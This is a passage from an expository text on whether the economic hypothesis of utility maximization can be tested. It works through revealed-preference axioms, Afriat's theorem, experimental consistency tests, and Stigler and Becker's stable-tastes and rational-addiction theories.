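Dasgupta and colleagues offer a counterexample to Boland's logic that has nothing to do with preferences. They consider the claim that for every person who grew up in an ordinary environment, there is some air pollutant, among those she breathed in her first year, that makes everyone exposed to it at that age completely bald by 25. This claim has the same form as Boland's statement and doesn't limit the number of people or pollutants. But any 30-year-old with hair refutes it, and nobody needs to examine the pollutants, because whichever one it was would have made her bald.

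Dasgupta and colleagues nevertheless agree with Boland that the maximization hypothesis is untestable. For Boland, the difficulty was showing that no ordering fits a person's choices. They reply that a violation of WARP is enough to show that, and that the difficulty is deciding what the options were, as with the party guest and the last apple. An observer who finds a violation has tested two claims together: that Ann chooses consistently, and that he has described her options as she sees them.

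They also use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to show how natural a violation can be. Ann and Ben each pick a move without seeing the other's. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Ben plays left | Ben plays centre | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Ann plays middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ann plays bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

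Middle never gives Ann a lower payoff than bottom and sometimes gives her a higher one, so Ben expects her not to play bottom. He can then gain only by playing right. Ann foresees this and plays top, for a payoff of 2. Now suppose Ann can no longer play middle. Ben can gain only by playing centre and hoping that she plays bottom. Ann foresees this too and plays bottom, which gives her 1, whereas top would give her nothing.

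Ann chose top when bottom was available, and bottom when top was available, which violates WARP. But both times she did as well as she could, given what she expected Ben to do. She ranks payoffs, and removing one of her moves changed the payoffs she could expect from the others. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that game theorists do not, in general, require a player's moves to fit an ordering. An observer who assumed that Ann ranks moves would have refuted a claim that no game theorist makes.

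A wrong description can also hide an inconsistency. If an observer classifies fruit by kind, someone's choices among apples and oranges may look orderly even though she cares about ripeness and chooses erratically between ripe and unripe fruit. So nobody can verify the hypothesis even for one person, and Boland does not need his argument that there is always another decision-maker to examine.

This reason for untestability applies much more widely than Boland's. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is an instance of the Duhem-Quine thesis, the difficulty that scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions. If joint testing is enough to make maximization metaphysical, most of physics is metaphysical too. Testability depends on whether researchers can check the other assumptions separately, as astronomers did when they looked for Neptune.

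In *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1987), Thomas Boylan and Pascal O'Gorman had already rejected both Boland's argument and Mongin's. They argued that Boland's treatment of the hypothesis as an all-and-some statement does not withstand scrutiny, but also that Mongin was wrong to call the hypothesis falsifiable on that reading. These positions are compatible, since Boland could have given a bad argument for a true conclusion, which is what Dasgupta and colleagues later said he had done. Boylan and O'Gorman also found Boland's defence of a metaphysical core unconvincing given the wider philosophy of science.

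### What survives of Boland's case

Boland was right that an untestable statement is not necessarily a tautology. Whether the hypothesis that every decision-maker maximizes something is a tautology depends on what "something" may include. If it may include a function that gives 1 to whatever a person did and 0 to everything else, then every decision-maker maximizes something, and we know this without observing anyone. On this reading we can't conceive of a person who maximizes nothing, though Boland said we could, and the hypothesis is the kind of tautology he warned economists against, in which the definitions cover every case.

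If "something" means a single ranking of options that the observer has described in advance, the hypothesis could be false, but a cycle of strict preferences can refute it. Neither reading makes the hypothesis what Boland claimed it was, a statement that might be false but that nobody could ever refute.

Boland himself disapproved of using the word "maximize" without limits. In the prologue to his 1992 book, he distinguishes explaining behaviour from explaining it away. An economist who is sure that everyone maximizes can explain away any apparent irrationality by supposing a more complicated utility function, and can treat involuntary unemployment as an illusion that would disappear if we could see all the costs. To explain behaviour, the economist has to state beforehand the form of what people maximize and not adjust it to fit what they do. By this standard, saying only that people maximize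 something does not explain their behaviour.

Boland's claim that maximization is irrefutable but not a tautology still holds on one reading of the hypothesis, though for the reason that Dasgupta and colleagues gave rather than his own. Suppose that Ann distinguishes some options and not others, whether or not anyone else knows which. The hypothesis then means that her choices fit one ranking of the options as she sees them. This may be false, because she may choose erratically even when she sees the same options each time. But no observer can prove it false from her choices, because he cannot be certain how she divides the options.

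Criticizing an irrefutable claim can still be useful. If an observer questions Ann and varies her circumstances, as the host could with his apples, the claim that she must have seen some difference between the two cups may become very hard to believe, even though nobody has refuted it.

This reading also creates a problem for economists who treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in choices. It requires a fact about Ann's mind, namely how she sees her options, to make one description of them correct and another mistaken. Those economists can't appeal to such a fact, so for them the hypothesis is true by construction until they settle on a description, after which it can be refuted.

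## Which restrictions make maximization testable

Economists who study spending usually decide how to describe the options before they look at any choices. They treat an option as a basket of goods, such as 2 units of coffee and 4 of bread, and ignore the weather, who the buyer was with and everything else about the purchase. This is not quite enough to make maximization testable, because a constant utility function still fits whatever people buy. Economists therefore also assume that people prefer a basket with more of everything.

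### Two purchases that conflict

Suppose that Ann has 10 to spend on coffee and bread each week, and that the prices change:

| | Cost of 2 coffee and 4 bread | Cost of 4 coffee and 2 bread | What Ann bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: coffee costs 1, bread 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 coffee and 4 bread |
| Week 2: coffee costs 2, bread 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 coffee and 2 bread |

In week 1 Ann could have bought the week 2 basket for 8 and spent the other 2 on extra coffee and bread. If more is better, that larger basket is better than the week 2 basket. She chose the week 1 basket instead, so she must rank it strictly above the week 2 basket. The same reasoning about week 2 gives the opposite ranking, so no ranking that puts more above less fits both purchases.

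The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Purchases violate GARP if a chain of baskets, each revealed preferred to the next, ends with one that is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Ann's two baskets form the shortest such chain. Longer chains matter too, since her cycle of coffee, tea and water did not violate WARP until someone offered her all three drinks together.

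### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a utility function that always assigns more utility to larger baskets will satisfy GARP, because a violation would mean that some basket had more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) call surprising in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*: if a finite list of purchases at known prices satisfies GARP, some such utility function fits every purchase. This version of the maximization hypothesis therefore implies nothing about such a list beyond GARP.

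Afriat's proof turns the search for a utility function into a search for numbers. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

- *u*ₛ and *u*ₜ are the utilities of the two baskets, *x*ₛ and *x*ₜ. The observer has to find them.
- λₜ is how much utility an extra unit of money would have given the buyer at the time of purchase *t*. The observer has to find this too, and it must be positive.
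- *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is what basket *s* would have cost at the prices of purchase *t*, so the bracket is how much more it would have cost than the basket the buyer took.

In words, basket *s* can be better than basket *t* by at most what the extra money would have been worth. If basket *s* was cheaper, the bracket is negative and basket *s* must be worse. For Ann, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both times, so the conditions are

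*u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁

*u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive. More purchases add more inequalities, but a computer can quickly check whether any numbers satisfy them all.

Suppose Ann had instead bought 4 coffee and 3 bread in week 1, and 3 coffee and 4 bread in week 2. Each basket cost 10 when she bought it and would have cost 11 in the other week, so she never chose one when she could have afforded the other. The inequalities hold with both utilities at 10 and both λs at 1. Afriat's method then gives a utility function in which a basket's utility is the smaller of its costs in the two weeks. Both of her baskets have a utility of 10, and nothing she could afford in either week has a higher one, because it would have cost no more than 10 that week.

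Nobody supposes that Ann thinks about groceries this way, and the observer found the function only after she had shopped. But he can now use her purchases to predict her next ones, by a method that *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock 2013) describes. Suppose that in week 3 both goods cost 1 and she has 7 to spend, exactly enough for either of her earlier baskets. If she buys more than 4 coffee, say 5 coffee and 2 bread, she violates GARP, because that basket would have cost 9 in week 1, when she spent 10 on 4 coffee and 3 bread, and she can still afford the week 1 basket. Buying fewer than 3 coffee conflicts with week 2 in the same way. So if her ranking has not changed, she will buy between 3 and 4 units of coffee, although she could afford anything from 0 to 7. Macaulay thought that nobody could infer a man's interest from his past actions and use it to predict what he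 would do next. The observer can do so here because he has assumed that Ann wants more and that her tastes will last until week 3.

### What "more is better" contributes

Without the assumption that more is better, the observer could say that Ann likes all baskets equally, which would make both of her original purchases best choices. Afriat's theorem needs only a slightly weaker assumption, that close to any basket there is another she would prefer. Under either assumption, the observer can't say that Ann was indifferent between the basket she bought and a cheaper one she rejected. She must have strictly preferred the one she bought, and Mongin's counterexample to Boland needed this strict preference.

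The assumption that people always prefer more money for both themselves and others can be false. Andreoni and Miller tested it in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). They fixed how many points each of two people held, 100 to 140 in total, and let one of them choose the value of a point, from 0 to 10 cents. In one version, the chooser had 10 points and a stranger had 130. At 10 cents a point, the chooser would get $1 and the stranger $13. A chooser who disliked the gap could set the value at 6 cents, which would reduce the chooser's payment to 60 cents and the stranger's to $7.80. They found that 23% of the people they tested this way did not always prefer more money for both.

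The test also depends on whether Ann can spend small amounts. If the shop sold only large packs, and she had no other use for the 2 she would have saved in week 1, she could not have used it to buy a better basket. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a maximizer may violate GARP when all goods come in whole units, but not if the maximizer can also buy a divisible good, even one the observer never sees.

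Economists often also assume that utility is continuous and concave. Concavity means, roughly, that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. Afriat's theorem shows that these assumptions add no testable restriction when the data are a finite list of purchases, because if any ordering that ranks more above less fits the list, a continuous and concave utility function fits it too.

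In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) give a general account of the part of a theory that data could contradict. They define a theory's empirical content as what is left after weakening the theory just enough that each remaining claim could be refuted by some finite set of observations. They prove that this content can always be written as a list of prohibitions, each of the form "these observations never all occur together". GARP is such a list, with one prohibition for each length of chain. The claim that Ann maximizes a concave utility function has the same empirical content as the claim that she has an ordering in which more is better.

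Whether maximization is testable depends on what can be observed as well as on how the hypothesis is worded. This refines Popper's view that universal statements are the falsifiable ones. "All swans are white" is universal, but someone who has no way of recording that a swan is not white cannot refute it. Similarly, an observer who can record that Ann considers one basket at least as good as another, but never that she doesn't, cannot refute the claim that she has an ordering, because she might be indifferent between all the baskets.

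Chambers and colleagues also apply their method to the theory that a person has several selves, each with its own ranking, and chooses between any two options by, for example, a majority vote. Three selves could produce Ann's cycle of drinks:

| | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | Coffee | Tea | Water |
| Self 2 | Tea | Water | Coffee |
| Self 3 | Water | Coffee | Tea |

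Suppose a person has three selves, each with its own ranking of drinks, and chooses between drinks by majority vote. Two of the three prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to water, and two prefer water to coffee, so the person's choices form a cycle. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that a theorist who can add as many selves as he likes can explain any pattern of choices between pairs. If he has to stop at three, he can't explain every pattern. With twenty drinks, for example, there are more possible patterns than ways for three selves to rank the drinks. Chambers and colleagues prove that when the number of selves and the voting rule are fixed, data could refute everything the theory claims. This holds even though the theory begins with the words "there are three rankings such that", and Boland thought that kind of wording made a hypothesis impossible to refute.

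### Measuring how badly a buyer fails

A buyer who makes one small slip in 50 choices violates GARP, and so does one who chooses erratically throughout. Afriat proposed an index to measure how serious the violations are. The observer counts a rejected basket as worse than the chosen one only if it cost at most a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent, and as strictly worse only if it cost less than that. The index is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear.

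Ann's rejected basket cost 8 out of 10 in both weeks. If *e* is above 0.8, then 8 is less than 10*e*, so each basket still ranks strictly above the other, which is a contradiction. If *e* is exactly 0.8, then 8 equals 10*e*, so each basket is only ranked at least as good as the other, which is possible if she is indifferent between them. Her index is therefore 0.8. Crawford and De Rock interpret this to mean that, if Ann has a ranking at all, she is wasting 20% of her budget, because she spends 10 on baskets no better than ones she could have bought for 8.

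The index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. If Ann's rejected basket had cost 10 instead of 8 in one of the weeks, she would still have violated GARP, but any reduction in *e*, however small, would have removed the contradiction, so her index would have been 1. Another measure adds up the money a trader could make by exploiting the cycle. For Ann's original purchases this is 2 + 2 = 4 out of total spending of 20, or 20%, and in the altered case it is 2 out of 20, or 10%.

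### What people do

Ostapiuk complained that economists could say a player in the dictator game maximized her utility whether she gave money away or kept it. Andreoni and Miller made this claim testable by varying the price of giving. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger. In one decision a token was worth 3 points to the student and 1 to the stranger, and in another these values were reversed. Most students made eight decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

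A student could satisfy GARP however generous or selfish she was. She would violate it if, for instance, she gave the stranger a large amount when giving was expensive and a small amount when it was cheap, and each time could have afforded her other choice with money left over. Eighteen students violated at least one consistency condition. Fourteen of them had an efficiency index of 1, meaning that a tiny change in their choices would have removed every GARP violation. Only three had an index below 0.95, a common threshold for serious violations.

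Many students also followed a recognizable rule. About 23% kept everything, 14% always split the money equally, and 6% gave each token to the person for whom it was worth more. Andreoni and Miller estimated utility functions for the rest and used them to predict the results of other experiments on giving, with some success. Because those predictions could have failed, they are a better answer than any number of consistent choices to the complaint that economists choose utility functions after the fact.

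Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a similar test to a much broader group, 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 decisions, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other, and the prices changed at random between decisions. A cautious person could buy the same number of points in both accounts, and a bolder one could put everything into the cheaper one.

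The average efficiency index was 0.881, so the typical participant came fairly close to maximizing some utility function but did not do so exactly. In an earlier experiment with students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they made 50 decisions, which gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, the index averaged 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger ones, and 3.3 points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes.

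Choi and colleagues then compared each household's wealth with the index score of the person most involved in its finances. With income, education and other characteristics held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15–19% more wealth. Also controlling for the household's income in earlier years hardly changed the result. This does not prove that consistency makes people richer, because something the researchers did not measure might cause both. But the index evidently measures something about people that matters outside the experiment, which would be hard to explain if consistency with maximization had no empirical content.

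A perfect score does not make a person's choices sensible. Twenty-nine participants put almost all their points into the same account every time, whatever the prices. Their choices were consistent because they maximized the points in that account. But whenever that account was the more expensive one, using the other would have given them the same chance of winning a larger amount.

Economists can catch this mistake by assuming that people care about how much they might win and with what probability, not about which account it comes from. A single choice can violate this stronger hypothesis. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a buyer who spends 2 on a bet that pays 1 if one of two equally likely events happens. The same money would have bought a bet that paid 2 if the other happened. She satisfies GARP, because one purchase cannot conflict with itself, but no ranking based on amounts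 and probabilities fits her choice. Choi and colleagues tested the hypothesis by combining each person's 25 decisions with their mirror images, in which the two accounts swap places, and treating all 50 as one person's choices. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

### Why a high pass rate can mean little

Ann violated GARP with only two purchases, but two purchases are usually too few to expose random choice. Suppose she had picked a basket at random from each week's budget line, as Becker's impulsive households did. Her week 1 basket is cheaper at week 2 prices only if it contains less than 3⅓ of a possible 10 units of coffee, which happens one time in three. The same holds for bread in week 2. She violates GARP only if both happen, so she would pass eight times out of nine without having any ranking.

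Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that researchers calculate this probability for the budgets in their own study. The share of random choosers who would fail is known as the test's power. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers and found that 78.1% failed with the eight budgets and 94.7% with the eleven. Random choices may be too easy a comparison, since real people rarely spend everything on one good by accident. So they also built artificial participants by drawing each choice from those that real students had made on that budget. With these, 76.4% failed on eight budgets and 85.7% on eleven. The real students passed far more often than the artificial participants, which suggests that each student had her own ranking.

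Andreoni and Miller also summarize four earlier experiments with consumer goods, by Cox, by Sippel, by Mattei, and by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry:

| Experiment | Goods | Budgets | How random choosers would do | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox (1997) | 3 | 7 | 49% fail | Supported maximization |
| Sippel (1997) | 8, including Coca-Cola and video games | 10 | 61% fail in one experiment, 97% in another | Most violated GARP |
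| Mattei (2000) | 8 | 20 | 99% fail | 30–50% had violations |
| Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) | 2, chips and juice, with children | 11 | 8.9 violations each, on average | Largely consistent from sixth grade on |

The results vary widely, partly because some tests are much harder to pass than others. Cox's favourable result is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of random choosers would also have passed. Some of Sippel's and Mattei's participants failed, so this version of the maximization hypothesis is false as an exact claim about everybody, and therefore cannot be a tautology.

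The same problem is worse in tests on household spending, because researchers cannot choose the budgets. Two purchases can conflict only if the budget lines cross. If prices stayed the same and Ann's income doubled, she would satisfy GARP whatever she bought, since she could not have afforded any basket on the new line on her old income. Household data can come close to this case when incomes rise faster than relative prices change.

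Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, therefore ask whether a pass is a success for the theory or a sign that almost anything would have passed. They use a measure devised by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, *r* − *a*, where *r* is the share of people who pass and *a* is the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows. If 96% of households pass, but 94% of everything they could have bought would also have passed, the score is only 0.02. A tautology scores 0 because it allows every outcome, so everybody passes.

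For the last session of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, *a* is about 0.05, and five of about 35 students had violations, so the score is roughly 0.8. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, representative panel of Spanish households and concluded that it could radically change economists' view of how well the theory performs, so household data that looked like good evidence for maximization may not be evidence for it.

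A researcher who wants the theory to pass can also choose tests that it cannot fail. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, study a proponent who presents evidence to a sceptic, and ask how large a data set must be to guarantee that some possible answers would contradict the theory. Suppose the theory is that Ann has a strict ranking of ten drinks. The proponent could offer her coffee against each of the other nine, and any answers she gave would fit some ranking. But any ten different pairs must include a loop, such as coffee with tea, tea with water and water with coffee, so some possible answers would contradict the theory.

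### What a pass or a failure shows

If Ann fails, at least one of the observer's assumptions is false, but as with any joint test, he cannot tell from the failure alone which one. Choi and colleagues mention that she may have miscalculated, clicked in the wrong place, or used a rule of thumb to avoid a hard calculation, or that her preferences may depend on something the observer did not record. Her choices will still satisfy GARP if that factor stays the same, but they may not if it changes between choices.

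Missing data can make the test impossible to fail. Crawford and De Rock report that if all the prices or all the quantities for even one good are missing, one can always fill in numbers that make the purchases consistent. If Ann also bought cheese and the observer never learned how much, he could not refute the claim that she was maximizing. The test works only if he can reasonably assume that the coffee and bread are all that matters, or that she ranks baskets of them without regard to what else she is buying.

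Sen's point about the gap between choices applies here too. Participants made all 25 decisions during the Dutch experiment and did not learn the results until the end, so they had little opportunity to change their minds about risk. A violation of GARP in ten years of a family's purchases may only reflect a change in what the family wants, for example after the birth of a child.

An observer could allow for changing tastes by splitting the purchases into groups and fitting a separate utility function to each. Crawford and De Rock describe a method of this kind that Crawford and Krishna Pendakur developed for purchases by many different people. It finds limits on the smallest number of utility functions that can explain all the purchases. For one person's purchases, that number would show how often her tastes must have changed. Ann's two weeks require two utility functions, one for each purchase,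 so allowing her tastes to change explains nothing. Changing tastes would explain much more for a family whose ten years of shopping required only two, one for before the first child and one for after.

If a person's purchases pass a demanding test, that is good evidence that a single stable preference ranking fits them, and an observer can use that ranking to predict what she will buy next. Researchers can apply the same test to anything that makes choices within a budget, including a language model.

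If Ann fails the test, the observer can look for evidence of a change in taste by bringing back the old prices. Suppose coffee costs 1 and bread 2 again in week 3, and Ann again buys 2 coffee and 4 bread. If her tastes had moved from bread to coffee and stayed there, she should have bought more coffee this time, so a change in taste can explain her choices only if her tastes also moved back. Another possible explanation is that she buys more of whichever good is more expensive.

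## Stigler and Becker's proposal to hold tastes fixed

An economist who can say that Ann's tastes have changed whenever her purchases conflict never has to give up the claim that she maximizes utility. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists stop using this explanation. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker meant that there is nothing to argue about because tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the maxim as advice to drop an argument once it comes down to what each side likes.

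Stigler and Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. If Ann drinks more coffee than she used to, or more than Ben does, the economist has to find something that made coffee cheaper for her or left her better off. The economist can't just say that she likes it more and leave the rest to psychologists. Stigler and Becker thought that economists who did this were usually disguising a failure of analysis.

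Popper similarly told researchers to keep the rationality principle and look for the fault in their account of the situation. But he counted a person's aims as part of the situation, so researchers could revise those too, whereas Stigler and Becker let economists revise only the constraints.

### An assertion about the world

Stigler and Becker called their thesis "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic", so they did not think they were offering a tautology. They thought nobody could prove it directly and admitted that it was easy to name things it did not yet explain, such as inflation. They wanted economists to choose between the two views of tastes by comparing their "analytical productivities", meaning which view led to more useful results.

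Stigler and Becker's thesis is hard to refute as they stated it. They held that economists can explain widespread or persistent behaviour without supposing that tastes changed. If nobody has found such an explanation for inflation, somebody still may, so a failed search doesn't count decisively against them. Near the end of the paper they conceded that the hypothesis was trivial in one respect, because it was only an instruction to apply ordinary economic reasoning as widely as possible. An instruction can be good or bad, but not true or false. Whether people's tastes are in fact stable and similar is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as a taste.

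### Households that produce their own enjoyment

In the usual theory, people get utility directly from what they buy. Stigler and Becker used a newer version, which Becker had helped to develop, in which households use what they buy to produce the things they enjoy. A household maximizes

*U*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₘ),

where each *Z* is something like a hot meal or the enjoyment of a concert. The household produces each one according to a production function:

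*Z*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(goods, time, skill, other inputs).

Nobody sells the enjoyment of music by the unit, so it has no market price. But it has a shadow price, which is what it costs a person to produce one more unit, given their skill and the value of their time. Suppose Ann could earn $20 an hour and needs half an hour of listening to get one unit of enjoyment. The shadow price of a unit is then $10. If she learns to follow the music better and gets the same enjoyment in 15 minutes, the price falls to $5. Her utility function hasn't changed, but the lower price gives her a reason to enjoy more music.

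Ann has built up what Stigler and Becker called consumption capital, skill or habit from past consumption that changes how much time or money later enjoyment takes. In most of their paper, they use consumption capital, or something like it, to explain what other people had seen as changes in taste.

### Music and heroin

The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that his taste stays the same while his skill at appreciating music grows, so the same enjoyment takes less time and he enjoys more music.

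It doesn't follow that he spends more time listening, because he now needs less time for each unit of enjoyment. The result depends on how strongly he responds to the lower price. Suppose the amount of enjoyment varies as π^(−*e*), where π is its shadow price and *e* measures the response. The time needed for each unit is proportional to π, so total listening time varies as

π × π^(−*e*) = π^(1−*e*).

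If practice halves the shadow price and *e* is 2, he enjoys four times as much music at half the time per unit, so his listening time doubles. If *e* is 0.5, he enjoys only 41% more music and his listening time falls by about 29%.

Heroin works the other way round. Stigler and Becker supposed that users want euphoria and produce it with heroin, and that past use reduces their capacity to produce it, so the shadow price of euphoria rises. If that price doubles and *e* is 0.5, the user gets 29% less euphoria but takes 41% more heroin.

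| What past consumption did | *e* | Enjoyment | Time or drug used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved the shadow price | 2 | Four times as much | Doubles |
| Halved the shadow price | 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| Doubled the shadow price | 2 | Down 75% | Halves |
| Doubled the shadow price | 0.5 | Down 29% | Up 41% |

Economists had usually said that addicts hardly respond to price because they are addicted. Stigler and Becker reversed this explanation, arguing that heroin use grows because the demand for euphoria responds so little to its price. They concluded that cigarette taxes, or prison for heroin dealers, would mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use much.

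These calculations leave out people's plans for the future, which the full model includes. An hour of music today makes later hours more rewarding, so Stigler and Becker subtracted the value of that future benefit from today's cost. A young listener has more years to benefit, and may listen a great deal partly as an investment. With heroin they added the future cost instead, so someone who foresees it may never start. They also argued that a person who foresees it and uses heroin anyway is better off than if somebody stopped him. This conclusion follows from the assumption that he is maximizing utility, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

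### Custom, advertising and fashion

John Stuart Mill had written that rulers follow the habits and traditions of their class, sometimes against their own interests. Stigler and Becker treated habit as a way to save the cost of making decisions. In their example, a shopper buys one unit of a good at a time and has to decide how often to compare prices. If a comparison costs *C*, the good costs *p*, and the price at her usual shop creeps up by a fraction δ with every purchase, she does best to compare prices once every

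√(2*C*/δ*p*)

purchases. Suppose coffee costs 1, comparing prices costs her 2 in time and trouble, and the price creeps up by 1% each time. She should compare prices every 20 purchases. An observer might watch her go back to the same shop 19 times and call her a creature of habit.

Stigler and Becker explained the conservatism of older people in a similar way. After a lasting change, such as a country's rapid economic development, the old adjust their behaviour less than the young. They argued that both may want the same things, but that the old have fewer years left to make the effort of learning new ways worthwhile.

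Advertising was a harder case, because John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its main function was to create desires. Stigler and Becker answered that it changes what people believe a product will do for them. Suppose a necklace costs 100 and gives its buyer one unit of prestige. If advertising convinces her that it gives 1.25 units, the shadow price of prestige falls from 100 to 80, while her desire for prestige stays the same. Stigler and Becker did not require the belief to be true, so a false advertisement also lowers the shadow price if the buyer believes it.

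Stigler and Becker insisted that their approach was more than a change of language, and they did derive a new result from it. In the usual theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no reason to advertise. In theirs, the necklace competes with large cars, furs and lavish parties, which all supply prestige at 100 a unit. Once buyers believe the necklace supplies an extra quarter-unit, the firm can charge 125. Advertising may therefore be most profitable where competition for the underlying commodity is strongest. This result assumes that firms in competitive markets can make their products seem different as easily as other firms can, and Stigler and Becker allowed in a footnote that it might fail without that assumption.

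Stigler and Becker explained fashion by a constant desire for social distinction. Each person's distinction depends partly on her own efforts and partly on what everyone around her is doing. If her neighbours start to dress better, she has to spend more on clothes to regain her distinction. So when everybody's income rises, each person spends more on fashion than she would have if only her own income had risen. They therefore expected people in rich countries to give more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even with identical tastes. They also expected fashions in visible goods that soon wear out, with more fashion in furniture than in houses and none in car pistons. Someone who attributes fashion to fickleness has no particular reason to expect this pattern.

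### Whether the freedom has only moved

Stigler and Becker objected to explaining behavior by changes in taste because this gave the economist "endless degrees of freedom". They thought explanations based on prices did not, because people consume less of anything that becomes more expensive. But their theory applies this law to enjoyment and euphoria, which nobody measures. An observer sees hours of listening or grams of heroin, and these can rise or fall after the same change in shadow price, as the table shows.

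Suppose Ann's listening time doubles. The economist can say that practice lets her get more enjoyment from each hour of music and that *e* is 2. If her listening time falls by 29% instead, he can give the same explanation and say that *e* is 0.5. If it halves, he can say that she has worn out her capacity to enjoy music, as heroin users wear out their capacity for euphoria. He never says that her tastes changed, but he can fit her behaviour as easily as an economist who does.

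Several critics have made this complaint. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, called Becker's theory a "rearrangement" of the usual one, noting Becker's admission that the usual theory can be derived from his. If so, Becker's theory allows any behaviour that the usual theory allows. An essay in Mises Daily responded to the argument that economists should avoid explaining behaviour by changes in taste because nobody can observe them. It objected that Stigler and Becker had replaced these changes with consumption capital, which is also unobservable.

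In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) modelled a person with a fixed utility function plus a term that raises or lowers the value she puts on one good from one period to the next. They showed that she buys exactly what she would have bought with constant tastes if she alone had faced a different price for that good. That price equals the market price minus the money value of her extra liking for each unit.

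Ann's two conflicting weeks of shopping provide an example. In week 1 she bought 2 coffee and 4 bread. In week 2, when coffee cost 2 and bread 1, she bought 4 coffee and 2 bread. Suppose that in week 2 she valued each unit of coffee at 1.5 more than before, which lowered its effective price for her from 2 to 0.5. At that price her week 2 basket cost 4 and her week 1 basket would have cost 5, so she no longer turned down a basket she could have afforded, and the conflict disappears. Her purchases fit equally well whether we say that she grew fonder of coffee, as an economist who believes in changing tastes would, or that she became better at enjoying it, as a follower of Stigler and Becker would.

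Adams and colleagues also proved that if the quantity of one good differs in every period, changes in taste for that good alone can explain any finite list of purchases. If an economist never measures a shadow price, he can always choose values for it that make the purchases consistent, as he can with any other missing price. Holding tastes fixed therefore adds nothing testable unless he also restricts the shadow prices.

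### Rational addiction

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy 1988) is the best-known attempt to supply such limits. In its model, a smoker's utility at any moment depends on how much she smokes, what else she consumes, and a stock, *S*, left by past smoking. The stock grows with each cigarette and fades at a steady rate. She knows this and plans her smoking over her whole life to maximize her utility.

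Becker and Murphy called a person addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. In their model, past smoking makes her next cigarette more attractive but also raises its full price, which is the market price plus the value of the future harm. She is addicted if the extra attraction outweighs the rise in full price. This is more likely if she cares little about the future or if the effects of past smoking fade quickly. A very strong addiction makes her consumption unstable, so it tends either to climb or to fall to nothing. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why people tend to give up strong addictions all at once, and why cigarettes and cocaine have few consistently light users.

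The model's predictions also differ from those of theories of habit in which people don't look ahead, such as Robert Pollak's. Suppose a government announces in January that the tax on cigarettes will rise in July. Pollak's smoker carries on as before until July, while Becker and Murphy's starts cutting down in January, because every cigarette she smokes now will make her want more later, when they cost more.

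To reach these results, Becker and Murphy relaxed the 1977 rule in several places. Stigler and Becker had said that applying it consistently ruled out a preference for the present over the future, and that assuming differences in taste had never illuminated any significant behaviour. Becker and Murphy let people differ in how much they care about the future, which is a difference in taste by any ordinary standard, and used this to explain why drug addicts tend to be present-oriented and joggers future-oriented.

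Becker and Murphy also let stressful events add directly to the stock of "consumption capital" that a person builds up through past consumption. Otherwise everyone who had never smoked would have a stock of zero, and differences in stock could not explain why only some teenagers take up smoking. Divorce, unemployment or service in Vietnam may well drive people to drink and drugs. But the stock is then no longer just a record of past consumption, and an economist trying to explain someone's addiction can usually find some stressful event in that person's life.

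Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have relatively little effect on addicts, whereas Becker and Murphy found that the effect of a permanent price rise may be small at first but grows, and in the long run tends to be larger for addictive goods than for others. Both papers assume fixed utility functions, so that assumption alone can't settle which is right. Each prediction depends on the particular function and how the stock enters it.

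### Cigarettes and milk

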